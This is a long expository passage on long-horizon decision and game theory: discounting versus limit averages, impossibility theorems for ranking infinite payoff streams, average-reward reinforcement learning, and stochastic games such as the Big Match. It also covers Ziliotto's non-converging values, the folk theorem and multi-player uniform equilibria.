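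The gap between expected and typical results is far wider when gains multiply. Suppose an agent stakes all its wealth on a fair coin toss every round, and the toss multiplies that wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The expected factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But in a long run about half of the tosses go each way, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. This gives a typical factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so in a typical long run wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

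After 100 rounds, an agent that began with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150 and a median wealth of about 52 cents. Runs with at least 65 wins account for over 90% of the expected wealth, though fewer than one run in 500 has that many. The betting agent has a higher expected wealth after every round than a rival that leaves its $100 alone. But after 100 rounds it is behind the rival in about 86% of runs, and the probability that it is behind approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

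Both numbers are correct. An investor who spreads money over many independent bettors has reason to care about the expected wealth. The median better indicates what will happen to one bettor who plays indefinitely. An analyst can also make the limit average reflect the typical run by counting the logarithm of wealth as the agent's total, so that each toss adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The long-run average per round is then about −0.053 with probability 1. But this changes what the payoffs measure, and an agent that values expected dollars would be right to keep betting.

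Sorin notes that one can take the expectation first or the limit first, and the order matters even when payoffs are bounded. In the contest with doubling blocks, suppose a coin toss decides which agent wins the first block. Each agent then expects 1/2 a point at every stage, so the expected running average is always 1/2. In every run, however, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (Roch and Wang, 2026) defines average reward as the lim inf of the expected running average, which gives 1/2 here. Taking the lim inf in each run and then the expectation would give 1/3.

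### Why no usable rule ranks every stream

Each rule so far has some defect, and economists have proved that this is largely unavoidable. They were studying fairness between generations, with each stage standing for a generation, but Zame points out that the same mathematics describes a perfectly patient agent in a repeated game. Two requirements seem modest. The Pareto principle requires that a stream rank above another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at some stage. Anonymity requires that rearranging the payoffs of finitely many stages leave a stream's ranking unchanged.

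Discounting violates anonymity, since it ranks 1, 0, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, …. The limit average violates the Pareto principle, since it ranks 10, 1, 1, … equal to 1, 1, 1, …. Overtaking satisfies both but leaves some pairs unranked. An ideal rule would satisfy both and rank every pair consistently.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no such ranking can be continuous, where continuous means that small enough changes to all the payoffs never overturn a strict ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can produce such a ranking, even if the only payoffs are 0 and 1. The reason is again that there are too few gaps between scores. Suppose the fractions between 0 and 1 are listed in some order, one per stage. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let stream r have a 1 at every stage whose fraction is below r and a 0 elsewhere. Changing one of its 0s to a 1 must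 raise its score, which leaves a gap between the old score and the new one. If s is larger than r, infinitely many fractions lie between them, so stream s has a 1 at infinitely many stages where stream r has a 0. Anonymity allows the extra 1 to move to one of those stages without changing the score, and the Pareto principle then ranks stream s above the improved stream r. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, so every real number would need its own gap.

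Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings can satisfy both requirements if they need not be continuous or represented by a score. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, which Gale and Stewart also used to construct an undetermined game. Zame and Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, showed by different methods that this reliance is unavoidable. Any ranking that satisfies both requirements therefore either leaves some pairs unranked or has no explicit description. Lauwers's result holds even for streams of 0s and 1s, and even if the Pareto principle applies only to improvements at infinitely many stages.

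Lauwers describes a construction that compares the running totals of two streams at every cut-off and favours the stream that leads on a "large" set of cut-offs. To rank every pair of streams this way, someone must choose, for each set of stage numbers, whether that set or its complement counts as large, and the overlap of any two large sets must also be large. For example, 2, 0, 2, 0, … leads after odd-numbered stages and 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, … leads after even-numbered ones, so the winner depends on whether the odd or the even numbers count as large. Anyone can make that one choice arbitrarily, but nobody can write down a rule that makes all the choices consistently.

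Zame also claimed, wrongly, that any ranking with anonymity must leave almost all pairs without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, adapted Svensson's argument to produce such a ranking under which almost all pairs have a strict winner. Zame had shown that neither the set of pairs won by the first stream nor the set won by the second contains a measurable set of positive size. He inferred the same of the two sets combined, which doesn't follow for sets this irregular. His other theorems, including the one about explicit descriptions, still hold.

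Weakening the Pareto principle makes a numerical score possible in some cases. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require one stream to rank above another only if it is no worse at any stage and better at all but finitely many. They prove that a score then exists exactly when the set of possible payoffs contains no subset ordered like the integers, endless in both directions. Such a score therefore exists for the prisoner's dilemma, whose only payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5, but not for an agent whose payoffs can be any number between 0 and 1.

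Their score is a poor guide to which agent did better, though. The stream in which the lowest payoff occurs fewer times ranks higher. If the counts are equal, the next-lowest payoff is compared, and so on, stopping at the first payoff that occurs infinitely often in both streams. An agent that earns 0 at every thousandth stage and 5 at all others would therefore rank below an agent that earns 1 forever.

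A more satisfactory solution exists for agents that fall into cycles, because the impossibility results depend on streams that such agents never produce. One can rank cyclic streams by their limit averages and break ties by the average lead in running totals. This method ranks every pair of cyclic streams, satisfies both requirements, and is easy to compute. It ranks 10, 1, 1, … above 1, 1, 1, …, because the average lead is 9, and ranks the two alternating streams equally, because the lead switches between 1 and −1 and so averages 0.

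### Discounted or average reward for AI systems

Developers who use reinforcement learning must choose between discounting and averaging whenever they train an agent for a task that never ends. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management and content recommendation as examples of such tasks. Most algorithms discount, even if the developer cares about long-run performance.

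*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the discount factor δ is part of the goal, not a fact about the machine's timing. A δ of 0.99 gives an expected horizon of 100 stages, which is 10 seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. If an engineer raises the rate to 100 actions a second without changing δ, the horizon shrinks to 1 second, and a different behaviour may become optimal.

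The obvious fix is to set δ close to 1, which works in the limit. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) uses the fact that the best discounted average approaches the best limit average as δ approaches 1. But how close δ must be depends on the task. If the opening payoff of stream A were 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 10/11 to 1,000/1,001, and an agent with δ at 0.99 would choose stream A for its opening payoff and earn half as much forever after. Kazemi and colleagues note that the critical value depends on the environment's dynamics, which the developer usually doesn't know.

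A large δ also makes learning harder. Discounted methods improve their estimates through repeated updates, and each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most δ. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its original size takes at most 44 updates if δ is 0.9 and at most about 4,600 if δ is 0.999. Constant rewards also make learning harder. Adding 1 to the reward at every stage doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task without an end, but it adds 1/(1 − δ) to every discounted total, or 1,000 if δ is 0.999, so the learner must detect small differences between large numbers.

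Wan and colleagues tested five well-known algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games converted into continuing tasks. All five performed poorly when the discount factor δ was large or when every reward was shifted by the same amount. Reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward, made the algorithms insensitive to such shifts and improved results on many tasks. Long-run performance still declined as δ approached 1, though much less sharply.

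Some of the difficulty was unrelated to the scoring rule. One algorithm did poorly on a simulated swimmer without restarts, but occasional random restarts made its advantage over random behaviour about 15 times as large. The swimmer's recorded angle could grow without limit as it turned, so the agent kept meeting readings it had never seen. Recording the angle within a single turn, which left the physics unchanged, raised performance by about ten times the advantage the algorithm had over random behaviour without restarts. Restarts also freed agents that had got stuck, such as a humanoid robot that stayed near the ground.

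In other tests, a robot that fell lost 10 points and returned to the start, but rewards after the fall still counted, so a fall was a penalty rather than a final defeat. Agents trained this way earned more in the continuing task than agents trained on separate episodes, because they accepted more frequent falls in exchange for higher rewards between them.

The alternative is to maximise the limit average directly. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the standard approach, which needs no discount factor. The agent estimates both its average reward and how far above or below that average the rewards following each situation are. Kazemi and colleagues apply this approach to requirements such as "return to the charging station again and again", which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. Their method translates the requirement into an average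 reward. In their tests, it reliably found the best behaviour during one uninterrupted run, where earlier methods sometimes failed.

Average reward has its own drawbacks. The updates no longer shrink errors by a guaranteed factor, as *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains, so proofs that learning succeeds need extra assumptions. The most important is that the agent can get from any situation to any other. Otherwise the best achievable average may depend on where the agent starts, and one early mistake can have permanent effects. Wan and colleagues excluded a hopping robot from their tests without restarts because it cannot stand up again after a fall. The limit average is also unaffected by any finite loss, so a developer who cares about damage in the first month of operation has to penalise it separately. In October 2026 *Statistical Foundations of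 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described many fundamental statistical questions about average-reward learning as open.

Roch and Wang recommend average reward for systems meant to run indefinitely, such as warehouse robots and financial markets. But they note that with several agents, the resulting game may have no equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current situation, even when every agent knows the environment perfectly. They prove that one exists if the situations are sufficiently connected, even when the agents plan for the worst among several possible environments. They also show that equilibria of the discounted game approximate this equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1, so developers can look for it with discounted methods, which are better understood.

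## Theorems on two opposed agents in a changing situation

Once the scoring rule is fixed, a zero-sum interaction usually has a value, the payoff that one agent can guarantee and the other can keep it from exceeding. But agents who don't know how long they will interact don't know what number of stages or δ to use, so the value is useful to them only if it converges as the horizon grows. The standard model for studying this is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953.

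A stochastic game has several possible states. At each stage both agents see the current state and choose their moves at the same time. The state and the moves determine the payoff and the probability of each possible next state, so an agent must weigh a move's immediate payoff against its effect on later states. A mean-payoff game on a graph is the special case in which only one agent has a choice in each state and that agent's move determines the next state with certainty.

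Shapley showed how to find the value for a given δ. The value of a state equals the value of a single-stage game in which each combination of moves pays (1 − δ) times the immediate payoff plus δ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one equation per state. The unknown values appear on both sides, but the equations have only one solution. For a fixed number of stages, backward induction gives the values.

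The snowball game, in which Eve hides or runs while Adam waits or throws, becomes a stochastic game if Eve earns 1 at the stage that makes her safe and at every later stage, and 0 otherwise. Her average value per stage is 1/2 with one stage, 4/7 with two and 21/34 with three. With discount factor δ, her value v satisfies v = 1/(2 − δv), so v = 1/(1 + √(1 − δ)). This is about 0.76 when δ is 0.9, 0.91 when δ is 0.99 and 0.99 when δ is 0.9999. Her value approaches 1 as the number of stages grows or δ approaches 1, and it is also 1 in the endless win-or-lose version.

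### The Big Match

The strategy that secures the value may depend heavily on the horizon, even if the value itself barely does. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette published in 1957. The numbers are Eve's payoffs, and an asterisk means that she also receives that payoff at every later stage, whatever either player does.

| | Adam plays left | Adam plays right |
|---|---|---|
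| **Eve stops** | 1* | 0* |
| **Eve waits** | 0 | 1 |

Eve wants to stop at a stage when Adam plays left. Until she stops, she earns a point whenever he plays right. Adam can hold her to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage, since stopping and waiting then have the same expected payoff.

Eve can also secure 1/2 if she knows how many stages remain. With N stages left, counting the present one, she stops with probability 1/(N + 1). When only one stage is left, she therefore stops with probability 1/2 and expects half a point. For larger N, suppose she can secure half a point per stage over the last N − 1 stages. If Adam plays right, she waits with probability N/(N + 1) and then expects 1 + (N − 1)/2 points, for N/2 overall. If he plays left, she gets N points with probability 1/(N + 1) and otherwise expects (N − 1)/2, which also gives N/2. The value is therefore 1/2 for every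 finite length.

The discounted value is also 1/2 for every discount factor δ. With discounting, Eve can use a memoryless strategy, called "stationary" in stochastic games. She stops at each stage with probability (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 1/101 when δ is 0.99.

This strategy fails badly if the game lasts longer than Eve planned for. If Adam plays right at every stage of a 10,000-stage game, Eve stops after about 100 stages on average and earns nothing more, so her average payoff per stage is about 0.01.

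In the endless game, no stationary strategy guarantees her more than 0. If she stops with any positive probability at each stage, Adam can play right forever, and she is practically certain to eventually stop at the wrong moment. If she never stops, Adam can play left forever, which also holds her to 0.

Varying the probability on a schedule fixed in advance doesn't help her, because there is some stage after which her chance of still stopping is below 1%. Adam can switch from right to left after that stage. If she stops before the switch, she gets 0 forever, and if she never stops, she earns 0 at every stage after it. Her expected limit average is therefore below 0.01, and Adam can make it as small as he likes by switching later.

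### Why Eve needs the record of past moves

In 1968, David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that solves this problem. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives a version of it. Eve first chooses a whole number M. She then tracks k, the number of times Adam has played right minus the number of times he has played left, and stops at each stage with probability 1/(k + M + 1)².

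If M is 9, her probability of stopping starts at 1/100. Each time Adam plays right, she earns a point and the probability falls, first to 1/121, then to 1/144, and so on. Each time he plays left, she earns nothing and the probability rises, from 1/100 to 1/81, then to 1/64. Once he has played left nine more times than right, she stops for certain.

The strategy works for two reasons. First, while Eve waits, Adam's left plays can never outnumber his right plays by more than M, so her total falls at most M/2 points short of half a point per stage. Second, the stopping probabilities balance the chance of stopping on left against the chance of stopping on right. If stopping on left counts as 1, stopping on right as 0 and not having stopped as 1/2, the strategy guarantees Eve an expected score of at least M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 when M is 9.

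To see why, suppose she can secure that amount from the next stage on. If Adam plays right, she loses everything with probability 1/100 and otherwise continues as if M were 10, so her expected score is 0.99 × 10/22 = 0.45. If he plays left, she wins with probability 1/100 and otherwise continues as if M were 8, so her expected score is again 0.01 + 0.99 × 8/18 = 0.45, and her guarantee doesn't fall in either case.

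Renault combines the two parts to prove that the player's expected average over T stages is at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T). When M is 9, this is at least 0.44 for any game of 450 stages or more. She can bring the guarantee as close to 1/2 as she wants by choosing a larger M, but the game must then run for more stages to reach that level.

It makes sense for Eve's strategy to depend on past moves, even though they have no effect on what she can earn from now on and using them looks like honouring sunk costs. Neyman (2026) explains in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that Eve wants to do well over many possible horizons at once. When the record so far favours her on some of them, she can adjust her later moves to protect her result on the others.

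She can do this only if she learns what Adam did. Sorin reports Elon Kohlberg's 1974 result in *New Approaches and Recent Advances in Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games*: if Eve gets no information about Adam's moves, the most she can secure in all long games is 0. She can then use only the timetables that Adam can beat. Yet the value is still 1/2 for each known length or δ, because the strategies that secure it don't use Adam's past moves.

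### When a long-run value exists

Two theorems show that the Big Match is typical of games with finitely many states and moves. In 1976 Truman Bewley and Kohlberg proved that in every such game, the discounted value converges as δ approaches 1, the finite-length value converges as the number of stages grows, and the two limits are equal.

The proof is algebraic. For each δ, finitely many polynomial inequalities describe the optimal stationary strategies and the values, so when δ is close to 1, the value is a power series in some root of 1 − δ. In the snowball game, the series is 1 − √(1 − δ) + (1 − δ) − …. Such a function cannot keep oscillating as δ approaches 1.

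This limit, called the asymptotic value, is roughly what a long game is worth when the agents know its length. It doesn't specify how to play if they don't know the length. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every such game has a uniform value, provided that both agents observe the states and each other's moves. This means that for any margin, each agent has one strategy that comes within that margin of the value in every sufficiently long game and for every δ sufficiently close to 1, so the agents only need to know that the interaction will be long.

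Mertens and Neyman's strategy generalises Eve's in the Big Match. At each stage, the agent plays optimally for a fictitious discount factor. If its payoffs have been higher than the value of the discounted game, it raises the factor towards 1 and plays more patiently. If they have been lower, it lowers the factor, though never below the starting level, and gives more weight to immediate payoffs.

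Neyman notes that simpler, stationary strategies are enough if only one agent has a choice in each state, or if the agents always keep returning to every state in a fixed group. Blackwell proved in 1962 that with a single agent, one stationary strategy is optimal for every δ close enough to 1. The Big Match meets neither of Neyman's conditions, because both agents choose at once and one of the moves is irreversible.

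The uniform value is an expected payoff, so it may not equal the payoff of any single run. If Adam tosses a fair coin at every stage of the Big Match and Eve uses the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy, she is practically certain to stop eventually, and her limit average is equally likely to be 1 or 0.

### Games whose values never settle

Researchers long expected the theorems to extend well beyond finite games with visible states. One extension lets agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as every number from 0 to 1/16. Theorists usually require the set of actions to be compact, which rules out ranges with missing endpoints. They also usually require the payoffs and probabilities to vary continuously with the actions.

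These conditions do not guarantee that values converge. In *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value*, Vigeral (2013) constructed a four-state game in which neither the discounted nor the finite-length values converge. The probabilities of moving between states are continuous, but the ratios between them keep oscillating as the actions approach 0. More patient agents choose actions closer to 0, so lengthening the horizon keeps moving them through the oscillation. Vigeral notes that in a game of this general kind, one agent can secure an average payoff of 1 if there are 100 or 10,000 stages, while the other can hold it to −1 if there are 1,000 or 100,000, and so on indefinitely.

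*Zero-sum repeated games* (Ziliotto, 2013) gives a simpler example. There are two temporary states, a low one that pays Eve 0 at each stage and a high one that pays her 1. At each stage in the high state, Adam chooses a number y, and play leaves the state with probability y. When it leaves, it goes with probability y to a permanent state that pays Eve 1 at each stage, and otherwise to the low state. Eve has the mirror-image choice in the low state, where she risks a permanent payoff of 0.

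Adam therefore has to trade speed against safety. If he chooses a small y, he is unlikely to suffer a permanent loss, but he stays in the high state for about 1/y stages. Let H be the expected horizon, 1/(1 − δ). Waiting reduces his total payoff by a fraction of about 1/(yH), and the risk of permanent loss reduces it by a fraction of about y. The sum of these fractions is smallest when y is 1/√H. With a horizon of 10,000 stages, he should choose 1/100, which means waiting about 100 stages and taking a 1% risk.

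Eve may choose any number between 0 and 1, but Adam may choose only 0, 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. If √H is a power of 4, his ideal number is available. He then loses about 2/√H on each visit to the high state, and Eve loses the same on each visit to the low state, so the value approaches 1/2. If √H is twice a power of 4, the nearest numbers available to Adam are half and double his ideal. With either one, he loses about 2.5/√H per visit, and the value approaches 2.5/(2.5 + 2), or 5/9.

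The value is about 0.50 when the expected horizon is 1,048,576 stages, 0.56 when it is four times as long and 0.50 when it is 16 times as long. The value keeps oscillating as the horizon grows because Adam's options have the same gaps at every scale. In a finite game with visible states, an agent can fill such gaps by randomising between a cautious move and a risky one, but here Adam gains nothing by randomising between the numbers on either side of his ideal.

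### Hidden states

Ziliotto's main example has finitely many states and moves, so it comes much closer to the conditions of the 1981 theorem. There are seven states, and each agent has two moves. Both agents see all the moves and payoffs, but neither sees the exact state. They receive public signals about it.

When Eve's payoff is 0, she can continue or quit. Each time she continues, a good or a bad signal appears with equal probability. After n good signals in a row, quitting carries a risk of 1/2ⁿ that her payoff will be 0 forever, but a single bad signal resets the count. Reducing the risk to 1/2ⁿ takes on the order of 2ⁿ stages, so she faces the same trade-off between speed and safety as before. Adam has a similar choice when her payoff is 1, except that his risk falls only with every second good signal. He can therefore choose only among the risks 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and the discounted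 value again swings between 1/2 and 5/9 forever.

This result refuted Mertens's 1987 conjecture that every zero-sum repeated game with finitely many states, moves and signals has an asymptotic value. Ziliotto also makes the swings much larger by widening the gaps between the available risks. The discounted value then swings between 1/2 and almost 1, and Ziliotto proves that the finite-length value doesn't converge either. In another version, the agents receive no signals, and the discounted value still doesn't converge.

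For agents that see their situation imperfectly, then, the long-run result of best play may not be a single number. In *Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2026) identify a class of games in which it is a single number. They assume that both agents start with the same belief, meaning the same probabilities for the hidden states, and update it from the same public information. The Doeblin condition, named after a similar one for Markov chains, requires that the agents' belief can always stop depending on where they started. For any strategies and any margin, there must be some fixed belief such that, whatever the agents believed at first, their belief after a set number of stages has at least some minimum probability of being within that margin of it.

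Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every game satisfying this condition has a uniform value, which doesn't depend on the starting belief. They round the beliefs to a finite grid, which turns the game into an ordinary stochastic game to which the 1981 theorem applies. The condition prevents rounding errors from accumulating over a long play because it repeatedly brings the true and rounded beliefs back together.

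A game satisfies the condition if every state can lead to every other state, with every signal possible, whatever the agents do. A game with two different permanent states cannot satisfy it, because agents who know they are in one will never come to believe they are in the other. The theorem therefore excludes the irreversible outcomes on which Ziliotto's example depends. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested a weaker requirement, a natural extension of one that works when there are no signals. They found a game based on Ziliotto's that meets this weaker requirement but has no uniform value.

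The uniform value may be impossible to calculate even where it exists. Under the Doeblin condition, an algorithm can approximate it to any accuracy if the number of stages and the minimum probability are computable for each margin. But no algorithm can decide in every such game whether the value exceeds a given threshold. Without the condition, even approximation is impossible in general. Omid Madani and colleagues proved this in 2003 for a single agent that receives no signals, a case where the uniform value always exists.

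### Uncertain time preferences

Stages can be weighted in ways other than plain averaging and constant discounting. An agent might discount later stages at a declining rate, or a company's managers might disagree about how much the future counts. Ziliotto (2014), in *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games*, explains that the 1981 theorem already covers many such cases. Any weights that never increase from one stage to the next are equivalent to a mixture of plain averages over different lengths. For example, the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 combine the one-stage, two-stage and three-stage averages in the proportions 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If the first weight is tiny, nearly all of the mixture consists of long averages, for which the uniform value is a good approximation.

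The result can fail if the weights go up and down from stage to stage, even when they are spread thinly over a long period. Suppose the payoffs alternate between 1 and 0 whatever the agents do. A rule that counts only the odd-numbered stages gives 1, and one that counts only the even-numbered stages gives 0, however many stages each covers.

Neyman studies agents who know only approximately how much weight each stage carries. He considers weights that never increase from one stage to the next, and measures the difference between two sets of weights by the largest gap at any single stage. By this measure, averaging over 1,000 stages is very similar to averaging over a million, since no stage's weight differs by more than 0.001. He proves that if a zero-sum game has a uniform value, small differences in the weights never change the game's value much. For any margin, a single strategy also comes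 within that margin of the best guarantee for all sufficiently similar weights. This strategy can change gradually as the weights do.

All finite games with visible states and moves have this property, though in the Big Match Eve needs the record of past moves to benefit from it. In Ziliotto's game with gaps, by contrast, Eve gets about 0.50 for one value of δ and about 0.56 for another that differs from it by less than one millionth.

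## Theorems on agents whose interests partly agree

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give an agent the same payoff, so the question in the previous section was whether that payoff converges as the horizon grows. When interests partly agree, the usual difficulty is instead that a single game can have infinitely many equilibria with very different payoffs.

### How a threat sustains cooperation

Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until either agent defects and then defects forever. Suppose Eve and Adam both use it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. As long as both follow it, each earns 3 at every stage, for a discounted average of 3. If Eve defects, she earns 5 once. Adam never cooperates again, so the best she can get at each later stage is 1. Her discounted average is then

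5(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 5 − 4δ

which is no more than 3 if δ is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.4 she would get 3.4 by defecting, and with δ at 0.6 only 2.6. Defecting at a later stage leads to the same comparison from that stage on, so both agents using grim trigger is an equilibrium exactly when δ is at least 1/2.

The threat is also credible, because once somebody has defected, each agent expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect. An equilibrium that remains one after every possible history is called subgame-perfect. Brice gives the example of a game in which two people get the chance to sign a document, one after the other, and earn money only if both sign. If both plan never to sign, neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because it requires the second person to refuse even after the first has signed, when signing would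 earn them money.

Punishment needn't last forever. If both agents defect for two stages after a defection and then return to cooperation, the defector gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 at each of the next two stages. This deters defection if δ + δ² is at least 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. A shorter punishment therefore requires more patient agents, but one accidental defection no longer ends cooperation permanently.

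### Why a known last stage removes cooperation

These threats work only if there is always a chance of another stage. If the agents know which stage is last, both would defect at that stage anyway, so a threat to defect then deters nobody. By backward induction, the same reasoning rules out cooperation at every earlier stage.

The conclusion holds for every equilibrium, including those that rely on empty threats. If an agent might cooperate in a supposed equilibrium, there is a last stage where this can happen. Both agents defect at every later stage, however expected play unfolds, so that agent could defect at this stage too and lose nothing afterwards. It would gain at least a point by defecting, so the strategies were not an equilibrium.

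The expected length of the interaction is therefore a poor guide to whether cooperation is possible. Cooperation is possible with a continuation probability of 1/2, where play lasts two stages on average, but not when play is known to last exactly a million stages.

One of the two conditions for this collapse is that agents pursue even tiny gains. Against grim trigger in a 100-stage game, an agent can gain at most 2 points, or 0.02 per stage, by defecting at the end. Agents that ignore gains this small can cooperate throughout.

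The other is that the single-stage game has only one equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues note that a fixed number of repetitions does make cooperation possible in some other games. Suppose Eve and Adam can also stay away. An agent that stays away gets 0 whatever the other does, and an agent that turns up alone gets −1. Both staying away is now a second equilibrium of the single stage, and it is worse for both than mutual defection. They can plan to cooperate for 97 stages and defect for the last three, but to stay away for the rest of the game if either defects early. An agent that defects at stage 97 gains 2 points and then loses 3, so neither does, and each averages 2.94 points per stage.

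### The folk theorem

Game theorists knew in the 1950s that endless repetition allows a huge range of equilibria, but nobody had published a proof, so the result became known as the folk theorem. It has two conditions:

- A combination of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the combinations in the single-stage game. Patient agents can produce it by playing the different cells in the right proportions.
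- It is individually rational if each agent gets at least its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to when it replies as well as it can. With two agents, this is also what an agent can guarantee by itself.

The version that Kovarik and colleagues use requires each agent to get strictly more than its minmax payoff. For any feasible combination of payoffs that meets this condition, there is a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ at or above it, some equilibrium gives the agents exactly those payoffs. The agents follow a plan that produces the payoffs, and if one agent departs from it, the others hold that agent to its minmax payoff forever. With the limit average, no threshold is necessary, because a gain at one stage does not change the average.

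*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* applies the theorem to groups whose members pay into a common pot. Members who are patient enough can sustain full contributions at every stage, even if full contribution is not an equilibrium of the single-stage game.

If Eve's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is plotted on the horizontal axis and Adam's on the vertical, the feasible combinations fill a kite with corners at (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5). Each agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the individually rational part of the kite is where both get at least 1. It has corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). Every point inside it is an equilibrium outcome if the agents are patient enough, so Eve's payoff can be anything from 1 to just under 4⅓.

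Some of these equilibria clearly favour one agent. In one, both cooperate at odd-numbered stages, while at even-numbered stages Eve defects and Adam cooperates. If either departs from this plan, both defect forever. In the long run Eve averages 4 and Adam 1.5. Adam accepts this because mutual defection would give him only 1. He is most tempted to defect at the odd-numbered stages, where following the plan gives him 3, 0, 3, 0, …, with a discounted average of 3/(1 + δ), and defecting gives him 5 − 4δ. Following the plan is at least as good for him as defecting if δ is about 0.84 or more. Exchanging the roles gives an equilibrium that favours Adam.

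| Plan | Eve's long-run average | Adam's long-run average | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | any |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Eve defects at every second stage | 4 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| Adam defects at every second stage | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |

With δ at 0.9, all four are equilibria. Eve wins in one, Adam wins in another and they tie in the other two, even though the rules, the payoffs and the agents' patience are the same in each. Who wins the repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on which equilibrium is selected. The same reasoning shows that competing sellers can keep prices high by threatening a price war, but it doesn't determine how they divide the profits.

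### What could select an equilibrium

Stricter definitions of equilibrium don't narrow the possible outcomes much here. All four plans in the table are subgame-perfect. They are also robust to uncertainty about patience, since each remains an equilibrium for every δ above its threshold. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) requires this robustness of strategies, which must stay rational for all sufficiently high δ at once. Even with this requirement, a folk theorem holds if the agents see each other's moves exactly.

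One could instead exclude any outcome when another is better for both agents. This rules out permanent defection but leaves the upper edge of the region, from (1, 4⅓) through (3, 3) to (4⅓, 1), and the agents have opposite preferences between any two points on it. Requiring symmetry would leave only (3, 3). That works for two identical agents, but it gives no guidance if one has more to lose or if their payoffs are in incomparable units.

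In some games, the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps changing as δ approaches 1. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) gives examples of such stochastic games and argues that a reasonable outcome may still stand out. In one of them, the only stationary equilibrium for any δ gives 1/2 to one agent and 0 to the other. To do otherwise, the first agent would have to pass up a sure 1/2 for almost no chance of anything better. But in another example, the payoffs that remain in the long run include (1, 1) and the line segment from (1, −1.5) to (3, −2), so making the agents more patient again doesn't single out an outcome.

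Which equilibrium the agents reach usually depends on something outside the mathematical description of the game, such as a convention, an earlier agreement, the way the agents learn, or a designer's instructions.

### Whether a long-run equilibrium always exists

A repeated game always has at least one equilibrium, because the agents can play an equilibrium of the single stage forever. Existence is much harder to prove in a stochastic game, where moves also change the state, but Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that a stationary equilibrium exists for any fixed discount factor δ. However, as in the Big Match, strategies that work well over one horizon may fail badly over another.

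In the long-run version, the counterpart of the uniform value is a uniform equilibrium payoff, a list with one payoff per agent. For any margin, there must be one set of strategies that, in every sufficiently long game, brings each agent within that margin of its listed payoff and lets no agent gain more than the margin by deviating. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and moves has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Whether the same is true for three or more players was still unknown in November 2026, and Neyman described the question that year as a foundational open problem.

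A game that János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze published in 1997 shows why a third player makes a difference. At each stage, agents A, B and C decide whether to wait or quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, with these payoffs:

| Who quits | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
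| B and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C and A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent would like one particular opponent to quit first. No equilibrium, even an approximate one, keeps each agent's probability of quitting constant across stages. But there is an equilibrium in which the agents take turns. A quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage while the others wait, then B does so at the second stage, then C, and so on. A's expected payoff is 1 whether it quits or waits, B's is 2 and C's is 1. If B quit during A's turn, its expected payoff would fall to 1/2. If C quit during A's turn, its expected payoff would still be 1. The agent that follows the starter does best, so even here the convention about who starts determines which agent has the highest expected payoff.

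This is an absorbing game, one with a single state that play can leave, after which the payoffs never change. Eilon Solan proved in 1999 that every absorbing game with three agents has a long-run equilibrium payoff. Solan and Vieille (2025) solved a broad class of games with more than three agents in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*. In these games, agents earn nothing until the game ends and receive a positive payoff when it does.

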